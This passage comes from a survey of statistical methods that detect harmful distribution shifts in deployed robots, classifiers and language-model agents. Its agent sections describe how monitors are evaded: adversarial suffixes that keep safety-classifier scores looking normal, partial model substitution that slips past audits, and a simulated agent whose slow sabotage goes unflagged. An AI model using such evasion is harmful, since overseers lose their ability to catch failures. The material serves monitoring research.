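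Because the method tracks the average risk since monitoring began, a long period of good performance can delay an alarm. If the robot mishandles 2% of the first 10,000 checked parcels and 20% after that, the average does not pass 8.1% until staff have checked about 5,100 more. To avoid this, the operator can start a new test at every input and raise an alarm when any test does. As with restarted martingales, this removes the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The guarantee becomes an average run length of at least 1/δ, where δ = δ_S + δ_T. For δ = 5% that is only 20 inputs, so the operator needs a much smaller δ.

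Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the method on a network trained on clean MNIST digits, setting the tolerance at a 10-percentage-point increase in the error rate. They gave it digits with motion blur, digits with a zigzag line across them, and digits moved within the image. Only moving the digits consistently harmed the network's performance, although it looks like the mildest change to a person.

They also tested a classifier that outputs a set of possible classes for each CIFAR-10 photograph, designed to include the right one at least 90% of the time. With a tolerance of 5 points, only the densest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful. Fog did less harm when they made the classifier output larger sets.

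### Using fewer labels

Checking thousands of parcels by hand is expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the work by having an auxiliary model label most of the inputs. The operator still obtains the right answers for a small random sample and uses them to correct the auxiliary model's mistakes:

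estimated risk = (risk on unlabelled inputs, by auxiliary labels) + (risk on labelled inputs, by true labels) − (risk on labelled inputs, by auxiliary labels).

Suppose the auxiliary labels imply that the robot mishandled 6% of 1,500 unchecked parcels. On 100 checked parcels, they imply 7%, but the robot actually mishandled 10%. The auxiliary model therefore seems to underestimate the error rate by 3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 9%.

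This estimate is right on average however inaccurate the auxiliary model is, provided the checked inputs are a random sample of the current stream. If staff checked only parcels that looked suspicious, the correction would be wrong. The method uses this estimate in the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas, with the same kind of limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

A good auxiliary model makes the estimate less noisy, so the alarm can be raised earlier. The method also multiplies the two auxiliary terms by a weight chosen from past data. If there are 15 unlabelled inputs for each labelled one, and the losses computed from auxiliary labels and from true labels have a correlation of 0.8, the best weight reduces the variance of the estimate by 60%. If the losses are uncorrelated, the best weight is zero and the method uses only the true labels.

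The gains in the experiments were smaller than this might suggest. At each step, the monitor received one labelled input and 15 unlabelled ones, and the limit on false alarms was a generous 25%. In one experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 photographs, and the average risk exceeded the tolerance at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a monitor that used only the labelled images. A monitor without true labels raised no alarm during the experiment.

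In another experiment, researchers monitored a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, as it answered questions. They made the questions harder from step 200, and the model's average risk exceeded the tolerance at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only monitor at about step 530. The new method's alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest auxiliary model and at step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1, still 250 steps after the questions got harder.

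### Using no labels

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no true labels in deployment. It trains a second model to estimate the deployed model's error on each input. These estimates are often inaccurate, so the method uses them only to separate inputs with high errors from the rest. It uses labelled reference data to choose two cut-offs, one that defines a high true error and one for the estimated error above which an input is flagged. The chosen pair catches the most high errors while keeping false flags below a set share of all flags, such as 20%.

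In deployment, the operator knows only what share of inputs the estimator flags. The method turns this into a lower limit on the share with high errors. Write P_now for probabilities in deployment and P_ref for probabilities under reference conditions:

P_now(high error) ≥ P_now(flagged and high error)
= P_now(flagged) − P_now(flagged but low error)
≥ P_now(flagged) − P_ref(flagged but low error).

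The last step assumes that false flags are no more common in deployment than in the reference data. Suppose the estimator flags 10% of reference parcels, 8% that have high errors and 2% that don't. If it flags 18% in deployment, at least 16% of parcels there have high errors, ignoring sampling error. A confidence sequence accounts for sampling error, and if the assumption holds, it keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit.

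The method has two versions. The cautious one compares the 16% with the share of all reference parcels that had high errors, including those the estimator failed to flag. The more sensitive one compares it with the 8% that the estimator flagged correctly. The sensitive version's guarantee therefore covers only errors the estimator can recognise, and these could become more common while other errors become rarer.

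The assumption can fail in a harmless shift. If the estimator predicts errors on grey parcels that the robot actually handles well, a new supplier that uses grey wrapping will cause many false flags, and the limit on false alarms will no longer apply. The method also misses pure concept shift, because the estimator uses only the inputs.

Amoukou and colleagues compared the sensitive version with a simpler approach, which puts the estimated errors directly into the test of Podkopaev and Ramdas. They simulated more than 7,000 shifts in four datasets by leaving certain groups out of the training data and bringing them back in deployment. The estimators explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors, but the sensitive version still detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. The simpler approach detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false.

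Real differences between places and years were harder to detect. The researchers trained models on one US state's 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied each model to other states and years. The new method detected 48% of harmful shifts, on average about 430 observations after they began, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. The simpler approach detected 1%. The researchers counted any increase in error as harmful, so many of the missed shifts may have done little damage.

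### Disagreement between models

Another way to predict harm without labels is to look for inputs on which equally good models disagree. Suppose the robot's training data contained no round parcels. Many models could fit that data equally well and still give different answers for round parcels. If such parcels become common, the models disagree more often, which suggests that some of the deployed model's answers are poorly supported by its training data.

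D3M, which Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, puts this idea into practice cheaply. The last layer of its network learns a probability distribution over possible outputs, from which the method can draw alternative predictions without training more networks. It then works in two stages:

1. Before deployment, draw many samples of reference inputs. For each sample, generate K alternative sets of predictions, measure how often each set disagrees with the model's usual answers, and record the highest disagreement rate.
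2. In deployment, calculate the highest disagreement rate for each window in the same way. Raise an alarm if it is above the value that only a share α of the reference samples exceeded.

The monitor needs neither labels nor the original training data after deployment, which helps when the data are private medical records. If nothing has shifted, the false-alarm rate for one window is about α.

The theory assumes that the right answer for any given input stays the same, which excludes concept shift. It also assumes that the candidate models include one that always gives the right answer. Under these assumptions, a drop in accuracy always increases disagreement with at least one accurate model, namely the perfect one. The reverse is less certain. Nguyen and colleagues give a condition under which a rise in disagreement would prove a drop in accuracy, but no actual shift can meet it. The condition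 requires disagreement to rise by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new inputs. This distance is the largest change in the probability of any event, and disagreement between two models is an event, so its probability can't rise by more than the distance.

An alarm from D3M means that the model's answers have become less certain, but they may still be correct. Nguyen and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms for shifts that do not increase disagreement. Their proof covers an idealized version of the method that searches all accurate models, whereas D3M samples only some of them.

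The table gives detection rates in percent at α = 10% for three shifts known to reduce accuracy. The heart disease data and the lymph node tissue images each come from different hospitals, and CIFAR-10.1 is the later collection made to match CIFAR-10. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the training data and must retrain models for each window.

| Method | Heart disease, 10 patients | Heart disease, 50 patients | CIFAR-10.1, 10 images | CIFAR-10.1, 50 images | Tissue, 10 images | Tissue, 50 images |
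|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38 | 69 | 40 | 74 | 89 | 99 |
| Detectron | 24 | 82 | 37 | 83 | 97 | 96 |
| Test on classifier outputs | 13 | 46 | 7 | 12 | 16 | 87 |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 9 | 27 | 24 | 5 | 42 | 69 |

Both disagreement methods did much better than the two ordinary shift tests, especially with ten inputs. But D3M was erratic on the heart disease data, where its detection rate fell to 25% with 20 patients and had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs with 50 patients.

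Nguyen and colleagues also tested D3M on hospital records, with a model that predicts whether a patient will die within 14 days. They trained one version on data from before 2018 and monitored it on data from each later half-year. Its performance hardly changed, and D3M raised fewer false alarms than the other methods. They trained another version only on patients aged 18 to 52, then added older patients to its input, and its performance fell substantially. All the methods detected this harmful shift, so D3M did better only on the harmless one.

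### Comparing a robot's costs with a training guarantee

Robots can often measure their own performance. A gripper can sense whether it has lifted an object, and a drone can record how close it came to an obstacle. Farid and colleagues use such measurements, scaled from 0 to 1, to test for harmful shifts after a few trials.

They first train the policy with a method based on PAC-Bayes theory, which gives a bound on the average cost under training conditions. The bound is the average cost in the training environments plus a penalty. The penalty shrinks as the number of environments grows, and it is larger if training has moved the policy further from its starting point. In n new environments, the robot then compares its average cost, C_new, with the bound, C_bound. If C_new is higher, the p-value for the hypothesis that costs have not risen is at most

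exp(−2n · (C_new − C_bound)²).

This holds if the bound itself is correct, which in the experiments had a probability of at least 99%.

The researchers trained a simulated robot arm on 500 mugs and obtained a bound of 0.1, so the arm should fail to grasp at most 10% of mugs. When they replaced the mugs with bowls, the method raised an alarm after four attempts in simulation and three with a real arm. Under the formula, two failures in two attempts are enough to give a p-value below 0.04. Smaller changes take longer to detect. In ten attempts, the arm would have to fail five times to raise an alarm at the 5% level. The formula assumes that the operator fixes the number of attempts in advance, so checking after every attempt would increase false alarms.

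In the drone experiments, the cost-based method rarely raised an alarm for harmless shifts. In one simulated setting, the researchers rearranged the obstacles in a way that barely changed the average cost. Two standard detectors based on the policy's outputs raised an alarm in 100% and 98.6% of trials, while the cost-based method did so in only 0.1%. With the real drone and the fan, ten flights were enough to raise an alarm at the highest wind speed, about 5 metres per second. When the researchers narrowed the gaps between obstacles instead, ten flights did not provide enough evidence for an alarm.

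The method can also show that conditions are no worse than in training. Training provides a lower bound on the average cost as well, and the new costs must be far enough below it to support this conclusion. If the evidence supports neither conclusion, the result is "unknown". A test on the inputs cannot show that conditions are no worse, since harm can occur without a shift in the inputs.

### Whether to test the inputs or the errors

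The main argument for testing for harm is that harmless shifts are common. If every new supplier or season raises an alarm, staff waste time investigating and may start to ignore the alarms. An operator who pauses the system each time also loses its output for no benefit. Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that an alarm should depend on whether a shift is harmful, regardless of its statistical type.

The argument for testing the inputs is that a test based on actual errors can't raise an alarm until errors have happened. Farid and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using predicted costs instead. Waiting for errors may be acceptable for a robot arm that drops a few bowls, but not for a system whose first failure is a crash. Labels can also arrive months late, as in fraud detection.

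Testing the inputs is most valuable when performance stays good for a while and then collapses. In the simulation of the aircraft that steered by camera at dusk, recency prediction raised an alarm more than an hour before the aircraft began to fail consistently. A test for harm might have classified the fading light as harmless for much of that time. Methods that predict errors from the inputs can also give early warning, but only if their predictions remain reliable under the new conditions.

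An operator can combine the two approaches by collecting labels after an alarm about the inputs. Suppose the robot normally mishandles 2% of parcels, and staff check 100 recent ones at random after each alarm. If they treat the shift as harmful when the robot has mishandled six or more of the 100, they will detect an increase to 10% about 94% of the time. If the error rate is still 2%, they will wrongly call the shift harmful less than 2% of the time. They also need to check some parcels when there has been no alarm, since a supplier who puts glassware in towel cartons may never trigger one.

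## Testing the streams of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads requests in ordinary language and chooses actions, often calls to tools that search the web, send email or change files. Its operator can run a two-sample test on the requests, the tool calls or records of whole tasks, and this choice affects which changes the test can detect.

### What to sample

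Xie describes each completed interaction as a prompt, a response and any feedback from a user or a tool. The operator can embed the text or count the tools. A shift may come from the prompts, the model, the documents it looks up, its tools or the rules about what it should refuse.

Suppose 10% of a customer-service agent's customers ask for a refund and the agent grants half of these requests, so it uses its refund tool in 5% of conversations. If this share rises to 10%, either twice as many customers are asking or the agent has started to grant every request. A test on tool choices can't distinguish the two. A test on the customers' first messages can detect only the first change. To check for the second, the operator can send the agent a fixed set of refund requests and compare its decisions with earlier ones. The two changes can also cancel out. If only 5% of customers ask and the agent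 grants every request, it still uses the refund tool in 5% of conversations.

An operator therefore has to decide whether to test for a change in the users, the model or the agent's behaviour.

| Sample | Changes it can reveal | Changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| First message of each conversation | Who uses the agent and what they ask for | Any change in the model |
| Responses to fixed test prompts | The model, its settings or its standing instructions | Any change in the users, and behaviour unlike that in the test prompts |
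| Tool choices in normal use | How often the agent takes each kind of action | What it does with a tool, such as which file it deletes |
| Whole trajectories (records of complete tasks) | The order and combination of steps | Anything the representation leaves out, and shifts too recent to affect many completed tasks |

Some of these samples also suit a standard test better than others. Xie points out that exchangeability is hard to justify for deployed language models, because users adapt to earlier responses and tools create feedback loops. First messages from different users avoid part of this problem, but later messages respond to what the agent wrote. Steps within one trajectory are correlated, as they are for a robot. Fixed test prompts are the easiest case because the operator can send each one separately, as often as needed.

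### Whether the users have changed

Prompts from real users shift a great deal. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, used WildChat, a collection of a million real requests to OpenAI models from April 2023 to May 2024. They kept the first messages of English conversations and made 192 pairings of training prompts with test prompts from a different period, user group or place. They trained 81 small language models on the training prompts. For each pairing, they compared one of these models with another model trained on the same kind of prompts as the test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which gave the better response.

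The table shows the average results. MAUVE is a similarity score based on embeddings. It is close to 1 when two collections of text are alike.

| | Other period | Other user group | Other place | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Comparisons lost to the rival | 44% | 87% | 88% | – |
| Comparisons won | 37% | 2% | 1% | – |

The user groups, which differed in when people joined and how much they used the service, had the smallest measured shift. Yet models trained on one group and used on another lost almost as often as models trained on prompts from a different place. Relying on the shift score alone would have meant badly underestimating these losses. The score was more informative for changes over time, where both the shift and the losses tended to increase as the gap between training and use grew.

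However, the loss rates for different kinds of shift are not directly comparable. In the comparisons over time, both models learned from the same early months, which may explain why they were more evenly matched. The study's main figure, an average loss of 73%, is the share of comparisons lost, not a drop in accuracy. Some of the difference between places may also come from language. One example prompt from Paris is in French, although the researchers meant to include only English. They measured shifts without running a detector, so the study does not show how quickly one would respond.

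### Attacks hidden in ordinary queries

A test on prompts can also detect misuse that isn't evident from any single prompt. In a model-extraction attack, an attacker sends many queries to a hosted model and trains a copy on its responses. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, studied attacks that used encyclopedia text, reading-comprehension questions and medical questions. They tried two existing methods that score one query at a time. One gave a random attack query a higher suspicion score than a random normal query 50% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and the other did so 70% of the time.

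Their own detector embeds the queries and uses MMD to compare a window of 1,500 with each of 20 batches of past normal traffic. It raises an alarm if the average of the 20 results exceeds a threshold. Only 5% of comparisons between two normal batches exceed that threshold. Across 14 combinations of attack and normal traffic, the detector flagged 0.3% of normal windows. It detected 59% of windows in which 5% of the queries came from an attacker, 94% of those with 10%, and all of those with 25% or more.

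The false-alarm rate is far below 5%, probably because the test averages 20 comparisons, and that average varies less than the single comparisons used to set the threshold. In a test on five of the combinations, the threshold was lowered to the score that 10% of normal comparisons exceed. Detection at a 5% attack share rose from 74% to 84%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 1.6%.

Detection required the large window. With windows of only 100 queries, the detector caught 1.2% of windows when attacks made up 5% of the queries and 4.8% when they made up 10%.

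The reference sample also has to be free of attack queries. When it contained 5% attack queries, the detector flagged 63% of normal windows but only 0.3% of windows with the same 5% attack share, since those matched the reference. An attacker can also choose queries that resemble normal traffic. In one experiment, this lowered detection at a 5% share from 84% to 70%, but it also lowered the accuracy of the attacker's copy from 76% to 67%.

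These experiments were offline, and most of the normal traffic came from datasets for a single task, such as classifying film reviews. A general-purpose service receives more varied queries, and their mix changes for reasons unrelated to theft, so an alarm alone would not be evidence of theft.

### Monitoring a safety classifier's scores

Many services use a safety classifier, a model that estimates how likely a prompt is to be harmful. The operator can use its scores as a ready-made representation, with one number per prompt. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested this idea with four classifiers and five kinds of shift. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from another source, such as reworded harmful requests or jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. A KS test compared the latest 100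 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200.

The detector eventually raised an alarm on all 800 streams, but on 68 of them it did so before the shift began. For 45 streams, it also raised an alarm on a matching stream with no shift. Counting neither of these overlapping groups as detections gives a detection rate of 86.8%. With windows of 100, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Leong later fixed two errors in the code and reran every stream, which barely changed these figures.

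The test was easy because the prompts changed from harmless to mostly harmful. A working classifier scores harmful prompts much higher, so the experiment mainly shows that the monitor detects harmful prompts the classifier can already recognise. Leong also tried 22 prompts with suffixes optimised to make one classifier rate them as safe. Their scores looked normal, and the monitor missed the shift in 38 of 40 runs.

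The false-alarm rate depended on the traffic. For one classifier's monitor, it was 4.3% on prompts from one source and 23.4% on harmless prompts from five sources, including creative writing and code. Setting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. Even the lower rates in the main experiment may be underestimates, since Leong used some of the same prompts to set the thresholds and check for false alarms.

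Leong also simulated streams in which only some prompts came from the new source. To detect at least 80% of shifts, the KS test needed 20% of prompts to come from that source. CUSUM needed only 4%, but took about 930 prompts. CUSUM's false-alarm rate on mixed traffic is unclear because it was 100% in one run and 6.6% in another, and Leong could not reconcile the two.

The study also aimed to adapt the classifier after an alarm. Leong used conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels meant to include the right one 90% of the time. To adapt, the method gives more weight to past examples that resemble the new prompts. The reweighting failed for three of the four classifiers. Their embeddings had so many dimensions that the method could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly, so it gave every past example the same minimum weight. Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions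 with PCA helped. For jailbreaks, one classifier's label sets then included the right answer 89% of the time, up from 56%.

### Whether the model has changed

An operator who rents a language model from another company may not notice if the company replaces it with a cheaper one. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests for this using the tools a model chooses. The researchers wrote 20 test situations, each with several tools that could do the same job, such as three calendar tools for scheduling a meeting. The request does not favour any of the tools, and they are listed in random order. The researchers collect 50 choices per situation from a trusted copy of the model and 50 from the service under test.

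They compare the choices using MMD with a kernel that equals 1 if two choices come from the same situation and are of the same tool, and 0 otherwise. MMD² then reduces to the sum of squared differences between the tools' shares, up to a constant factor. Suppose the trusted model picks the three calendar tools 70%, 20% and 10% of the time, and the service picks them 40%, 40% and 20% of the time. The sum is 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.14. With 50 choices from each, chance alone would produce about 0.02 on average. They set the threshold with a permutation test that shuffles the choices only within each situation.

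Wang and colleagues tried this on 36 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and raised no false alarms when they compared each model with itself. Smaller samples also worked fairly well:

| Choices per situation | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total queries to the service | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Pairs of models distinguished | 65.6% | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% |

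The main advantage of testing tool choices rather than text is that they depend less on hidden instructions. Providers often add a system prompt, a standing instruction that the customer does not see. The researchers added three such prompts to each of five models without changing the models. The tool-choice test raised an alarm in one of the 15 cases, compared with ten for Model Equality Testing, an earlier method that applies MMD to the text of responses. Fifteen cases are too few to estimate either rate precisely. These alarms are false if the operator only wants to know whether the model changed, but an operator who relies on the wording of its responses might want to know that the wording had changed.

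A provider can avoid detection by substituting the model only some of the time. If half the responses come from the substitute, the differences in shares halve and their squares fall to a quarter. When Wang and colleagues mixed GPT-4o with the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, the test raised an alarm when 40% of the responses came from GPT-4o, but not when 50% did. A provider could also train a substitute to imitate the genuine model's choices. In the researchers' experiment, this worked for the situations used in training but not for new ones, so keeping some situations secret helps.

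### Whether the agent's behaviour has changed

Many agents have rules that block forbidden actions, but an agent can follow every rule while its mix of permitted actions changes. Fernandez (2026), in *From Admission to Invariants*, tested a detector for such changes using LangGraph, a framework for building agents. A script that picked tools at random with set probabilities replaced the language model. For the first 50 steps, the probabilities were 75% for safe tools, 20% for "boundary" tools of intermediate risk and 5% for risky tools. Over the next 200 steps, they moved steadily to 15%, 75% and 10%. The agent also began to delegate tasks through longer chains of other agents.

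The detector computes a weighted sum of three numbers: the difference between the current and original mix of tools, the average risk of the tools used, and the change in the length of the delegation chains. It raises an alarm when a smoothed version of this sum reaches 0.20. Across six runs, the alarm came an average of 126 steps after the drift began, with a standard deviation of 8. The agent never used a forbidden tool, so it never triggered the rules.

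By step 126, the drift was almost two-thirds complete, and boundary tools made up about 55% of choices. A much simpler test, counting the tools outside the safe class in the last 50 steps, would have detected the drift sooner. An unshifted window has about a 0.1% chance of containing 23 or more such tools, and the expected count reaches 23 about 95 steps after the drift begins. The threshold of 0.20 does not correspond to any chosen false-alarm rate. In one of Fernandez's simulations, a stretch from before the drift scored 0.15.

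The delay also depends on the speed of the drift. In another simulation, which lasted 300 steps, the alarm came at step 256. When Fernandez spread the same change over 1,000 steps, the alarm came at step 794. The score of another detector, which used a rolling reference, peaked at step 261 of the shorter simulation and then fell as the reference began to include the new behaviour.

*Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, 2026) used a second constructed experiment to test whether a change in permitted actions could warn of later violations. The experiment simulated a population of agents with eight kinds of action, one of them prohibited. In the drifting runs, the frequencies of the seven permitted actions changed for 70 steps before the prohibited action became more common. A violation was counted once the prohibited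 action's share passed 10%.

The indicator compares the current mix of actions with the expected one using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which averages the Kullback-Leibler divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint. It raised an alarm a median of 65 steps before the violation, compared with 12 steps for a monitor that only counted prohibited actions. Both had false-alarm rates of at most 5%.

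The researchers built this advantage into the scenario. For 70 steps, the indicator had a change to detect while the monitor of prohibited actions had none. They acknowledge this and claim only that the indicator can help when such an early change occurs. If the prohibited action had become more common without an earlier change, the indicator would have had no head start. If the permitted actions had changed without leading to violations, its alarms would have been false warnings. Each step sampled 400 decisions, so a warning of 65 steps corresponds to 26,000 decisions. A single agent that makes a few decisions a minute would provide far less evidence in the same number of steps.

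### Groups of agents that learn

When agents have memory and learn from one another, their normal behaviour keeps changing. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five agents that asked each other questions and remembered the answers. In every round, the researchers asked every agent the same 50 questions, ten of which had correct answers that changed over time. They embedded the agents' answers and reduced them to one number for the whole group. They raised an alarm when this number was too many standard deviations from its average in a reference period.

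With a fixed reference period, the agents' normal learning caused repeated alarms. A rolling reference of the last 200 rounds avoided most of them. Helm and colleagues then made one agent give a set phrase instead of a real answer, up to 75% of the time. When the agent made this change within 10 rounds, the detector raised an alarm. When the change took 800 rounds, the monitored number stayed mostly within its limits, although the other agents' accuracy gradually fell and did not recover. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off between flagging legitimate learning and missing slow sabotage. Their calculation for each round used data from later rounds, so it would need changes before it could run live.

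### Evidence from real deployments

There is little evidence of how well these tests work on deployed agents. The WildChat prompts came from real users, but Seegmiller and Preum analysed them after they had been collected. None of the studies described here raised an alarm on a live agent's traffic and then checked whether something had gone wrong.

The closest work to testing agents' streams is auditing commercial language-model services. Wang and colleagues report that an earlier audit with Model Equality Testing flagged 11 of 31 services offering Llama models. Their own test flagged two of nine open-weight models offered through OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models. Model Equality Testing flagged eight of the nine, including those two. For five of the nine, the provider's token counts were higher than they should have been, which suggests hidden system prompts. Such prompts might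 explain some of the disagreement between the tests, but the providers do not disclose what they run, so nobody can say which alarms were correct.

Fernandez also ran the behaviour detector in n8n, a tool for automating workflows, on a sequence of tool calls generated for the test. The detector raised an alarm nine steps after a shift. *Recursive Governance* (2026) tested another monitor on simulated agents and reports that the monitor flagged all seven agents with artificial drift and none of the ten others. The drifting agents scored at least 3.3 times the threshold, and the others scored at most 0.9 times the threshold.

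*Agent Drift* (2026) projects from a simulation that such drift could reduce the share of tasks completed successfully by 42% and lead to 3.2 times as many human interventions. Neither figure comes from agents in use.

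## Whether an alarm can come before the harm

A late alarm can still prompt an investigation or retraining, but a pause has to come in time. The time to harm runs from the start of a shift to the last moment at which a pause would still prevent the harm. A pause works only if

t_collect + t_compute + t_stop < time to harm.

t_collect is the time from the start of the shift until the detector has enough evidence for an alarm, t_compute is the time the test takes to run, and t_stop is the time from the alarm until the agent is at rest.

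*Goal-oriented Communication for Fast and Robust Robotic Fault Detection and Recovery* (2026) sets out a similar time budget for a robot that gets help from a nearby server. The budget runs from the fault to the end of the robot's recovery movement. In between, the robot sends a description of the scene to the server, where a language model chooses a response, and the server sends back a command. The budget doesn't include time to fill a window, which is often the longest part of the delay for a two-sample test. A better algorithm can shorten that part only so far, because there is a theoretical limit on detection delay.

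### Slow wear, compounding errors and irreversible acts

A shift caused by wear is the easiest to detect before it does harm. Suppose the parcel robot's rubber gripper pads wear down, and a sensor measures how far each parcel slips. The average slip rises steadily by one standard deviation over 10,000 parcels, after which the robot starts to drop glassware. At 2,000 parcels a day, the harm begins after five days.

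The operator compares the average slip in each window of 100 parcels with a long reference record. With α = 0.1%, the alarm sounds when the average rises by 0.31 standard deviations, and there is one false alarm every 50 days on average. The alarm comes within 20 windows, or one day, half the time and within 28 windows 95% of the time. This leaves days to switch the robot off, even if someone has to do it in person.

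When errors compound within one episode, there is far less time to raise an alarm before the harm. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, points out that a robot's failures can arise from a series of related prediction errors. A small error puts the robot in an unfamiliar position, where its next error is likely to be larger.

Suppose a robot arm is 1 mm off course when a shift begins, the error doubles every second, and the arm drops its load when it is 32 mm off. The time to harm is at most five seconds. A camera taking 20 frames per second fills a window of 100 frames just as the load falls. If consecutive frames have a correlation of 0.9, those 100 frames provide only about as much information as six independent ones.

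A sliding window can raise an alarm before all its frames are shifted, but averaging makes a growing error look smaller than it is. A monitor that checks each frame against a 12 mm threshold raises an alarm after 3.6 seconds, which leaves 1.4 seconds to stop the arm. At that moment, the average error over the last five seconds is only 3 mm.

Real failures can happen within seconds. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), more than half of a real robot's task failures were failed grasps, which happened 4.7 seconds into the episode on average. In simulations, the average time to a failed grasp was between 9 and 12 seconds.

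The hardest case is when the first shifted input leads to an irreversible act. Suppose a language-model agent that tidies a company's files deletes a folder with no backup the first time it receives a new kind of request. The harm is done before a second shifted input arrives. Recency prediction needs at least 13 episodes to raise an alarm, and Leong's monitor of safety-classifier scores took about 40 prompts on average. Faster computing would not help, because both methods have to wait for more inputs.

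A window of one input would not reliably give an alarm before the harm, unless that input is unusual in itself. Suppose the share of fragile parcels doubles from 10% to 20%, and the operator accepts a false alarm on 1% of parcels. The best test on a single parcel raises an alarm for one fragile parcel in ten, chosen at random, so it has a 2% chance of raising an alarm on the first parcel after the shift.

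A window test could at best prevent deletions after the first. To prevent the first one, the operator needs a safeguard on the action itself, such as requiring a person to confirm every permanent deletion.

### The docking experiment

Luo and colleagues tested recency prediction on a physical robot with a problem that grew slowly. The robot imitates a spacecraft by floating almost without friction on a granite table and pushing itself with jets of gas. It uses a camera to steer towards a docking target. In each episode, it had 20 seconds to get within 10 cm of a point half a metre in front of the target.

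The target was intact for the first 30 episodes, which served as training data for the detector. After each later episode, the researchers stuck another white strip across the target to simulate paint chipped off by docking. The detector raised an alarm at episode 21, and the robot first failed to reach the target at episode 30. The two conformal martingales, which use older methods, raised no alarm before the failure.

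A margin of nine episodes leaves plenty of time for a pause, since the detector takes less than two seconds to update on a laptop. But the margin depends on how fast the target deteriorated, which the researchers chose. If they had added three strips after each episode, the robot would probably have failed at about episode 10, before the detector could have raised an alarm even if all its guesses had been right. They also describe only one run, so we can't tell how much the margin varies.

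Luo and colleagues see recency prediction mainly as a way to inform decisions about later deployments. They do not intend it to stop an agent within an episode, even after a sudden, unusual event, because one cannot tell from a single event whether the distribution has shifted or something rare has happened, and more images from the same episode add little evidence. The method can prevent harm only if disaster is still avoidable for some time after the shift begins.

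In the aircraft simulation, the alarm came well before the failures when the light faded gradually at dusk. A knocked camera changes the images suddenly, and the alarm then took about 22 runs. The researchers confirmed that this change can make the aircraft run off the runway, so an accident could easily come before the alarm.

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar delay for a test based on MMD. A simulated robot arm carried out household tasks, and the researchers changed conditions such as the lighting or the camera position every 60 episodes, with no signal to the detector. In one set of tasks, the MMD test raised its alarm a median of 17 episodes after the change. In dim light, the robot failed in 38% of episodes instead of 17%, so it would fail six or seven times during a delay of that length instead of about three.

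The researchers also replayed recorded runs of real robot arms controlled by four different models. The test raised an alarm for only one of the four. It needed 30 runs as a reference sample, but there were only 15 before the task or the robot's software changed, so the reference sample included runs from after the change.

### Pooling data from a fleet

If a test needs m episodes and each of k robots completes r episodes an hour, collecting the data takes about m/(k·r) hours. Suppose the test needs 20 episodes and each lasts ten minutes. One robot takes three hours and 20 minutes to collect them, while 20 robots working at the same time take ten minutes. Adding robots cannot reduce the wait below the length of one episode if the detector uses only complete episodes.

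Luo and colleagues suggest that a large enough fleet could make their method useful even for rapid shifts, provided the change does not cause failure immediately. In their runway simulation, the aircraft began to fail consistently about 80 minutes after monitoring started. The detector needs at least 13 runs, so a run has to occur about every six minutes for the alarm to come in time. One aircraft could hardly taxi that often, but a busy airport can supply enough runs from many aircraft.

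Pooling does not reduce the number of shifted episodes the fleet goes through before the alarm. Suppose each shifted episode has a 1% chance of causing an accident. If the test needs 20 of them, the chance of at least one accident is 18%, whether one robot completes them in an afternoon or 20 robots do so in ten minutes. A fleet therefore helps most when the danger grows with time, as it does at dusk. If each docking chipped the paint on a target shared by many robots, the fleet would wear out the target as fast as it supplied evidence.

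Pooling can also slow detection if the shift affects only one robot, for example because its camera has been knocked. In a fleet of 20, that robot supplies 5% of the episodes. For a KS test, the number of episodes needed grows as the inverse square of the affected share, so the pooled test needs about 400 times as many. The fleet produces episodes 20 times as fast as one robot, so the wait is about 20 times as long as with a test on that robot alone. The operator can test each robot separately as well, but 20 tests require stricter thresholds to control false alarms.

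Finally, robots that work in the same place are not independent. If a cloud passes over a warehouse with skylights, every camera records the change. When measurements from any two of k robots have correlation c, the k measurements are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) · c)

independent ones. With 20 robots and a correlation of 0.2, this is about four. A test that treats them as 20 independent episodes will raise too many false alarms.

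### Computing time and the time to fill a window

Almansour and Tonguz measured how long detectors take to process aerial photographs. The six methods that score one photograph at a time took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per photograph on a graphics processor. The window tests generally took longer. Their speed depended on the software as well as the statistic. For example, the KS test ran faster in one library than in another. MMD requires more calculation than the KS test but took less time because it ran on the graphics processor, while the KS test ran on the main processor.

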